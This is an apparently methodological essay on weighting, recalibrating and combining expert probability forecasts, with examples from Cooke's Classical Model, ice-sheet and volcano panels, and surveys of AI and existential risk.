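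The comparison should include the uncorrected forecasts. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice to measure how well an existing clinical model performs on new data before updating it. In the largest set of yes-or-no experiments by Berta and colleagues, 832 in all, the uncorrected forecasts beat about half of the competing methods, and the best methods beat only about 60%.

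In the running example, the uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.154, and the intercept-only map scored 0.18 on left-out questions. Shrinking the intercept with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 lowered the map's score to 0.156. This removed nearly all the harm of an unnecessary correction, but the score was still slightly worse than that of the uncorrected forecasts. The shrunken map turns a forecast of 0.1% into 0.13%.

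The analyst should fix the prior's standard deviation before running such a test. Trying ten values and reporting the best left-out score would use the held-out outcomes for fitting. An analyst who wants to choose the value from the data has to choose it again in each round, using only the questions that remain, and with eleven questions left the choice would mostly reflect chance.

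## Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, weights each expert by how well they answer seed questions, whose true answers are known. Unlike a recalibration map, it does not change the experts' estimates. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore avoids the word "calibration", which engineers take to mean adjusting the experts as one would adjust an instrument.

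The model is designed for quantities, such as a rise in sea level, not for events that either happen or don't. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) proposes a separate calibration measure for experts who give probabilities of events, and tests it on geopolitical forecasts.

### The calibration score

Cooke, in *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the procedure. Each expert gives three values for each of about ten seed questions: a 5th percentile, which she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50th and a 95th. These divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts the true values that fall in each interval and calculates the discrepancy

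D = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the observed share of true values in interval k, and pₖ is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a discrepancy at least this large. A score near zero means that her percentiles fit the outcomes badly.

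Suppose Dora answers ten seed questions, and her four intervals contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true values. Four of the ten lie outside her 90% intervals, but she should expect only one to do so. Her discrepancy is 20 × (0.4 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 ln(0.3/0.45)), or 6.2, which gives a score of 0.10. The table compares her with other possible results.

| True values in the four intervals | Discrepancy | Calibration score |
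|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 (Dora) | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (Emil) | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The first row is the best possible result with ten questions. The chi-squared approximation is rough in samples this small. It gives a probability of 10% for a discrepancy as large as Dora's, but the exact probability is about 6%.

### From scores to weights

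An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by a margin, usually 10% at each end. The information score is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

averaged over the questions, where rₖ is the share of the range that interval k takes up. If Dora's percentiles typically lie at 40, 50 and 60 on a range from 0 to 100, her information score is 1.15. If Emil's lie at 45, 50 and 55, his is 1.76.

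Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. The product is 0.116 for Dora and 0.003 for Emil, so in a panel of two she would get 97% of the weight, even though his intervals are half as wide. Within a panel, calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by much less, so calibration largely determines the weights.

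The analyst also gives zero weight to every expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries the possible values, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If Dora's distribution gives a 5% chance that the sea will rise by more than two metres and Emil's gives 20%, the combined probability is about 5.4%. With equal weights, it would be 12.5%.

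### Ice sheets and volcanoes

In 2018, a panel of 20 experts used this method to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions, which asked for three percentiles each for accumulation, run-off and discharge in Greenland by 2100, in millimetres of sea-level rise, with 5 °C of warming. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) gives the combined estimates. With 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' contribution by 2200 was 7.5 metres. For high emissions, the 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 included rises of more than two metres.

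The panel answered 16 seed questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) lists where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. One expert had 2, 6, 6 and 2 true values in the four ranges of the distribution, which gives a calibration score of about 0.4. Another had 4, 6, 2 and 4, for a score below 0.001.

But many of the errors were common to the whole panel, and changing the weights does little to correct such errors. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile of 18 of the 20 experts. Nane and Cooke calculate that differences between questions explain 55% of the variance in where the true values fell, and differences between experts explain less than 2%.

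The table shows how performance weighting changes Colson and Cooke's results for three earlier panels. Each arrow points from the equal-weight combination to the performance-weighted one.

| Panel | Experts | Seed questions | Calibration score | Information score | Ratio on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 2012 | 10 | 11 | 0.49 → 0.40 | 0.52 → 1.55 | 0.88 |
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei | 14 | 16 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.84 |
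| Tristan da Cunha volcano | 18 | 17 | 0.17 → 0.99 | 0.36 → 1.26 | 2.57 |

On the ice-sheet and Tristan da Cunha panels, the weighted combination has the same scores as the best single expert, so one expert received all the weight. For ice sheets, this tripled the information score and slightly lowered the calibration score.

The last column shows the product of the two scores under performance weights divided by the product under equal weights, calculated only on seed questions not used to set the weights. By this measure, performance weighting improved the Tristan da Cunha panel's result a great deal and made the other two panels' results slightly worse.

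### Performance on held-out questions

Colson and Cooke ran the same test on 33 studies. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split. With ten questions, there are 45 such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and the geometric mean of the ratios was 1.44. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this favourable would be about 0.1%.

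Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of them, with a mean ratio of 1.63. Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tried every possible split in 62 studies, and Colson and Cooke report that performance weights scored higher in 45.

These ratios combine calibration with information, and the gain came from information. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the earlier 33, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which is equivalent to making the 90% intervals about half as wide. A client who mainly wants an accurate probability for an extreme outcome may not want to give up any calibration for narrower intervals.

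Weighting also seems to improve the central estimates. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weight median in 74% of held-out predictions.

The benefit varied widely across Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, with the ratio ranging from 0.44 to 7.5. The method works best when the panel includes at least one well-calibrated expert. In the later set, the ratio averaged 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below.

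The first such test was less favourable. Robert Clemen held out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, a result that is not statistically significant. Cooke replied that holding out single questions biases the test against weighting.

Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the observed outcomes, the two get equal weight. If one tail is held out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast gives that tail only a 32% chance. Holding out any toss shifts weight towards the expert who gave its outcome the lower probability.

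Williams and colleagues compared both performance-based and equal weighting with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts discuss their estimates and agree on one distribution. The discussion method did best, but they tested it on only one panel, which was helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease.

### Honesty and the calibration score

Clemen and other critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, because an expert can sometimes improve it by misreporting her beliefs. An expert who knew all ten answers would score 0.55 if her intervals contained them all, with five above her medians and five below. She could raise her score to 0.83 by setting her intervals to exclude two of the answers.

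Nane and Cooke reply that the product of the two scores, with a cut-off, is proper in the long run, meaning that over many questions an expert can expect to do best by stating the percentiles she believes. They also argue that rules designed to reward honesty on single questions are poor measures of quality. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

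In another of their examples, two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using ten values from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.17. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains on 1% of the days, and when the second gives a higher one, it rains on 99%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.09.

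Nane and Cooke count this against the Brier score. But the second forecaster, like Clara in the first section, is the more useful of the two once the forecasts are remapped. The long-run argument also gives little protection when the panel answers only ten questions.

### How far ten questions can rank experts

A small difference in luck can produce a large difference in experts' calibration scores, and therefore in their weights. Suppose Dora and Emil are equally skilled, and each of their 90% intervals actually has a 50% chance of missing the true value. On ten questions, each expert has a 38% chance of four or fewer misses and a 38% chance of six or more. If Dora has four misses and Emil has six, her calibration score is 56 times his.

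The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Leaving out one of Dora's misses would raise her score from 0.10 to 0.27. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight with at least one set, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0 to 1 across the sets. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

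Clemen suggested that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions to work well. Nane and Cooke agree that small samples reveal only large differences between experts, but reply that the differences are usually large. Colson and Cooke report that the best expert's calibration score is typically several hundred thousand times the worst expert's. The example of Dora and Emil shows why such ratios exaggerate differences in skill.

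Cooke and colleagues provide a better reply by testing whether the differences between experts are only luck. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the members of a panel, which produced imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

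The test is strong evidence that experts really differ, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts on about a fifth of the panels might not. The test doesn't show that ten questions can identify the best expert on a given panel.

### Seed questions with a common cause

The calibration score assumes independent questions, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If an unexpected event moves all those quantities together, many true values will fall in the same interval, and even a well-calibrated expert will score poorly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that positive dependence makes the score too severe.

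In Calleo's simulations with ten questions, 3% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the questions were independent, and 14% did when the questions were strongly dependent. With 100 strongly dependent questions, the share rose to 68% because the formula counted each additional question as new evidence.

Calleo's simplest proposed correction is to divide the discrepancy by a design effect, the actual number of questions divided by the effective sample size. If fifteen questions carry as much information as ten independent ones, the design effect is 1.5.

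With a design effect of 1.5, Dora's score would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 and Emil's from 0.002 to 0.018, making hers 13 times his instead of 56 times. Existing software has a setting that makes this adjustment, though until now analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its value. Calleo also offers a simulation-based version, which is more accurate when there are few questions.

To estimate the design effect, Calleo checks whether the correct answers to questions that share a region, period or type of quantity tend to fall at similar points in an expert's distributions. The calculation uses only the order of those points, so an expert's constant bias or overconfidence isn't counted as dependence. In three panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

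Even a modest design effect can change experts' scores and weights. Calleo recalculated 45 published studies with an assumed design effect of 1.25, and in 29% of them more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts. With a design effect of 1.5, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75% to 61%.

The correction is limited because all the experts are scored against the same true values. If every true value is higher than an expert expected, we can't tell from the data whether she is biased or a single unexpected event raised them all. A fairer score also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In the simulations, forecasts made with the corrected weights were usually about as accurate on new questions as those made with the uncorrected weights, or slightly less accurate. Harsh scores did little harm in these simulations because most of the experts they penalized were miscalibrated.

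### A panel whose members are all overconfident

Weighting can only select from the answers the experts gave. On the political violence panel, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the Classical Model gave 98% of the weight to the highest-scoring one. After Calleo's correction, that expert's score was 0.047, or between 0.01 and 0.10 under other assumptions about the dependence. The other 14 still scored about 0.01 or below. The correction reduced the best expert's weight to 85% but did not change the conclusion that the panel was poorly calibrated.

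Concentrating the weight on a few experts can make overconfidence worse. When experts give narrow intervals in different places, the average of their distributions is wider than most of the individual ones, which partly offsets their overconfidence. A combination that relies on one expert loses this benefit.

Remapping can correct an error that all the experts share. If their 90% intervals contain only 60% of the true values, and the errors follow a normal curve, remapping would make the intervals about twice as wide.

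Suppose that the right probability of a catastrophe is 10%, and that every expert on a panel states log odds twice as extreme as the evidence justifies. Their answers will cluster around 1.2%, perhaps from 0.8% to 1.8%. Any weighted average of them falls in the same range, so no choice of weights can get near 10%. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.5 and no intercept turns 1.2% into 10%, but the analyst has to estimate that slope, and in the twelve-question example its standard error was about 0.6.

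Weighting works better than applying one map to every expert's answer if one member of the panel is calibrated and there are enough seed questions to identify her. The model could then give most of the weight to her estimate of 10%, whereas a map with a slope of 0.5 would change it to 25%.

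## How the questions are put to the experts

The form of a question can change the probability an expert states far more than the correction applied afterward does. In the twelve-question example, the intercept-only map multiplied the panel's odds by 2.3. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 existential risk tournament, the median probability of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 when the organizers changed the answer format.

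### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates to state, as percentages, the probability of human extinction by 2100 and of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed people ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

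| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No sensible recalibration map could reconcile the two sets of answers. Platt scaling without an intercept would need a slope of 5.6 to turn 5% into 1 in 15 million, and that slope would also turn a forecast of 20% into 0.04%.

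The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Percentages may have raised the first answers. Someone asked for a percentage tends to think of the numbers from 1 to 99, and may say 1% or 5% to mean "very unlikely". An expert who believes 0.02% but answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0 and 1%, and 1% is fifty times what she believes. Han and Budescu describe a related end-of-scale effect, in which errors near 0% or 100% are lopsided and tend to move estimates towards 50%.

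The examples may also have lowered the second answers. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the newborn's chance of becoming president. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their numbers depended on which examples the researchers had listed.

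Karger gives an example of the opposite mismatch between words and numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but put the chance that it will cause human extinction at about 15%.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see odds, but only for events at least as common as dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime risk of 1 in 100. The group with odds should give lower answers if the unit matters more, and the group with percentages should if the examples matter more.

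It is not known whether experts are as sensitive to the format. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, giving a personal view in a comment under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If a change of format divided an expert's answer by only a thousand, 6% would become 0.006%.

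Researchers can test question formats on risks whose frequency they know. Karger suggests asking for the chance that someone dies from lightning or a bee sting, and said that early results from a few hundred people favoured some formats. Such tests avoid the shortage of outcomes described earlier. If the known frequency is 1 in 300,000, a single question can reveal a hundredfold error, while yes-or-no questions about events that rare would need hundreds of thousands of outcomes. But an expert who can accurately estimate the risk of lightning may still misjudge a catastrophe that has no known frequency.

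The layout of the answer form has smaller effects. In a survey about health, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended question with two visual scales from 0% to 100%, one of which showed a magnifier after a click. Both scales drew fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially from people who were less comfortable with numbers. This would help with the "fifty-fifty" answers that Platt scaling cannot correct. But a plain visual scale is too coarse for the probability of a catastrophe, because on a line 1,000 pixels wide, 0.1% is one pixel from the end.

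### Which event the experts have in mind

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about AI disasters of two very different sizes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a threshold between them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk.

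| Survey | Event | Deadline | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Wave 9 | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

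A newspaper could quote either 62% or 1% as the experts' probability of an AI disaster by 2050. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* cites a median of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, which falls between the two conditional answers in the second row. Saeri and colleagues point out that the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, and that its probabilities by 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%.

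The word "or" in the thresholds matters as much as the number of deaths, because damage alone can meet them. Wave 9's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the Delphi study's is a million deaths or the same amount of damage. An expert thinking of a very expensive cyberattack could give the same probability for both, although the Delphi threshold sounds like mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the Delphi result as a 20% risk, over five years, that AI acquires dangerous abilities to make weapons or does mass harm "that could kill millions". That description omits that a financial loss with no deaths also counted.

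The two surveys' estimates also differ in a way that their thresholds for deaths and money can't explain. Experts in Wave 9 gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62%, this implies a probability of about 16% by then. The Delphi figure is 21.5%, for only one of the 24 risks. Unless intangible harms make up the difference, it should be lower than the Wave 9 figure, because any AI event that kills a million people or costs over $100 billion would also meet the Wave 9 threshold.

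Intangible harms probably explain part of the gap, since the Delphi study counted outcomes such as global democratic collapse. The panels were also different, and a mean is usually higher than a median when a few experts give very high answers. The answer form may also have contributed. Delphi experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and spread it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts' average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49, compared with 3 for an even spread, so they did not do exactly that. But the form might still have led them to put more probability on catastrophe than a direct question would.

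Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below their 10% reference line. As they summarize the scale, "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no obvious place. They also warn against adding up the risks. Experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than 21.5%, the probability of the most likely risk. The researchers didn't ask for the combined probability, so their results can't be used to determine where between these limits the experts would put it.

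The experts' written reasons helped to reveal a flawed question. The survey asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but its severity scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question, which might have looked like ordinary disagreement from the numbers alone. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main results.

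### Conditional questions

In Wave 9, experts answered questions about the larger catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median answers were as follows.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
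| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional questions separate disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its danger. Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and consider no other scenario. If one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 1.4% and 4.6%. An analyst who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

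These answers can also be checked against each other, without waiting for a catastrophe. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one related to AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of about 6.7%, or 4.7% for everything else. The two remainders are similar, as they should be if AI progress hardly affects the other risks. This comparison is only approximate, because medians of different questions need not add up. Some experts objected to separating AI from other risks, arguing that it is becoming so entangled with them that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine.

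A condition must be defined as carefully as the event. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a scenario with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce AI risks, and the probability for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. They kept the description brief to avoid anchoring the experts on a spending figure, but acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies.

A conditional seed question produces a usable outcome only if its condition is met. If an analyst asks forty of them and each condition has a 25% chance of being met, the analyst can expect to use only about ten to fit a calibration map.

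### Votes mistaken for probabilities

To combine conditional answers into one probability, the analyst needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP's survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". LEAP's first report, in November 2025, presented the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

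A predicted share of the vote is different from the probability of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Similarly, an expert might be sure that AI in 2030 will fit the middle scenario best, but expect 23% of the panel to disagree and choose the rapid one. She would answer 23% for the rapid scenario while giving rapid progress almost no chance.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will choose the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that none will. Her average prediction for the share of panelists who choose it is 51%, but her median prediction is 100%, and the question doesn't specify which one she should give.

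A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The critic had also objected that the report left out the words "best matching", which the institute quickly agreed to restore. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the main error in both the report and its announcement. In the revised text, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to consider the rapid scenario the closest match.

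The correction fixed the report but could not recover the missing probabilities, because nobody had asked for them. Panelists also read the scenarios differently. The critic thought that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, while some respondents thought it had already come true.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see each other's anonymous estimates, compare their reasons and clear up differences in how they understood the question. They don't have to agree before each gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates mathematically.

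Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use what they describe as a modified Delphi method to estimate the risk from cyberattacks that use AI. They break the risk into parts rather than asking experts directly for the probability of a disaster. The parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. For each part, an expert gives a most likely value and an interval around it. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from these estimates to produce a distribution for the total damage.

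Breaking a question into parts makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, and it may be possible to check some parts, such as the number of attacks in a year. But small errors in the parts multiply, so if an attack has six steps and experts overestimate the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.5, the combined probability is about 11 times too high. A map fitted to answers to direct questions about whole events would not correct this.

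Discussion can improve a panel's estimate or make it worse. The table shows how three kinds of discussion would change the errors of the thirty experts from the first section, whose shared error was 1 in log odds. All errors are given as standard deviations.

| What happens in the discussion | Spread of private errors | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the panel's average | 0.75 | 1.04 |
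| Everyone moves halfway to one persuasive colleague | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| New evidence halves the shared error | 1.5 | 0.57 |

When experts move their estimates towards the group average after a discussion, they look more certain, but the average is no more accurate. Moving towards one colleague's estimate brings their answers just as close together, but spreads that person's private error to everyone. The average then contains as much private error as an average of fewer than four independent experts. New evidence helps most, even if the experts end up no closer together. An analyst therefore can't judge a discussion by how much the answers converge, and should keep both rounds of private estimates and the reasons for any change.

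Discussion may do little to change experts' forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not much change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters, despite rewards for sharing good arguments.

AI extinction was a partial exception. According to the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points but reduced it by less than a fifth in log odds. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' original estimate. Karger cautions that news during the tournament may have caused some of the change.

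The format of the discussion may partly explain why participants converged so little. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had wanted to arrange calls to explore disagreements. But more time doesn't seem to be enough, since a later project, in which people with opposing views on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, also produced very little convergence.

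### Rewards when nothing resolves

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is impossible when the outcome is decades away or would leave no one alive to reward. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for such questions. The organizer randomly assigns accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Forecasters can then get feedback within days, even about an event in 2050. LEAP's question about future votes similarly used a panel's later judgment in place of an outcome.

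Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another team's median rewards agreement, whatever its source. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If her score depends on the squared difference between her forecast and that median, she should say 1%. If both teams say 1%, or both say 20%, nobody can improve her score by changing her answer alone. The hope is that forecasters have no other way to guess what careful forecasters will say, so their best strategy is to study the question carefully and report their own conclusions.

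Karger and colleagues recognize this problem and list collusion and low-effort guessing among the outcomes the rules have to prevent. Keeping the teams apart makes collusion harder, but both could still rely on the same well-known number. Some experts in the 2022 tournament, for example, based their forecasts on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

Even when both teams make an honest effort, reciprocal scoring can't reveal an error they share. If everyone's odds are three times too high, each team can still predict the other's estimates perfectly. The method can reduce careless answers and random variation, but not the shared error that a recalibration map is meant to correct.

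Karger and colleagues therefore treat scores of this kind as imperfect substitutes for accuracy. They would trust the scores only if using them reduced noise or bias, or helped to predict things that researchers can check. They also propose "shadowing", which pairs each question about the world with one about the other team's answer. An analyst could pair the seed questions in this way and test whether the people who predict the other team well also predict the outcomes well. With forty outcomes, the analyst could detect only a strong relationship, and even that might not hold for forecasts of a catastrophe.

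In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This might mean that better judges see less risk, or only that people with lower estimates had a better idea of what the other participants would say. The tournament's unresolved questions can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

### One form for seed and target questions

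A recalibration map corrects answers to a particular kind of question, so the analyst should settle the question format before fitting the map. Suppose a panel overstates risks threefold when it answers seed questions in percentages, but understates the risk of catastrophe tenfold when it answers the target question as "1 in X" beside a list of rare events. A map fitted to the seed questions would divide the target forecast by three, making it thirty times too low.

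The seed and target questions should use the same unit, examples and kind of threshold and, as far as possible, the same time horizon. If the target is the probability of a single event, the seed questions shouldn't ask for vote shares or conditional probabilities. The answers to both should also come from the same stage of the procedure. Discussion can remove some of the random error in individual answers, which changes the slope of the calibration map they need, so a map fitted to private first estimates may not suit estimates given after a discussion.

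A single unit for every question has to suit both small and large probabilities. "1 in X" works for small risks, but 75% becomes an awkward 1 in 1.33. "How many chances in 100,000" can express both 75% and 0.1% as whole numbers, though the large denominator might influence the answers. A pilot on risks with known frequencies would help show whether it does.

The analyst can also measure how the format affects answers to the target question by randomly giving half of the panel each version. With fifteen experts in each half and private errors of 1.5 in log odds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.55. If one format triples the odds relative to the other, the expected difference is two standard errors. Neither this comparison nor a map fitted to forty seed questions in one format can show which format is right, so if the two halves differ by a factor of ten, the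 client needs to see both answers.

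## Combining the experts' estimates

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Three common ways to combine these estimates are the mean, which gives 5.2%, the median, which gives 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 0.66% when converted back to a probability. The analyst has to choose one before fitting a recalibration map to the combined forecasts, because a map fitted to one kind of average may not suit another.

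### Three rules and five answers

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, here 5.2%. The median is the middle answer, here 1%. With an even number of experts, it is usually the average of the middle two. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is equivalent to averaging the log odds and converting the average to a probability. The five answers have log odds of −9.21, −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39. Their average is −5.01, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66%. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds also work with unequal weights, such as the performance weights of the Classical Model.

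The table shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% | 5.2% | 1% | 0.66% |
| The lowest becomes one in a hundred million | 5.2% | 1% | 0.11% |
| The highest becomes 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.95% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, 20%, which contributes 4 of the 5.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive than the mean to the lowest estimate. Dividing one of the five experts' odds by 10,000 divides the combined odds by the fifth root of 10,000, or about 6.3.

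The rules can differ even more on real panels. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, converted the forecasts from the 2022 tournament into annual risks. For extinction caused by AI, the mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%. For natural causes other than pathogens, the highest of these three estimates was 179 times the lowest. The individual forecasts varied far more. For AI extinction, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th.

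### Answers of exactly zero

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other experts say. Experts occasionally give such answers. Grilo counted the zeros on four extinction questions in the tournament, each with about 160 answers.

| Extinction from | Answers of exactly zero | Of these, from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 of 157 (3%) | 5 |
| AI | 7 of 163 (4%) | 6 |
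| Nuclear war | 10 of 161 (6%) | 8 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 9 of 159 (6%) | 6 |

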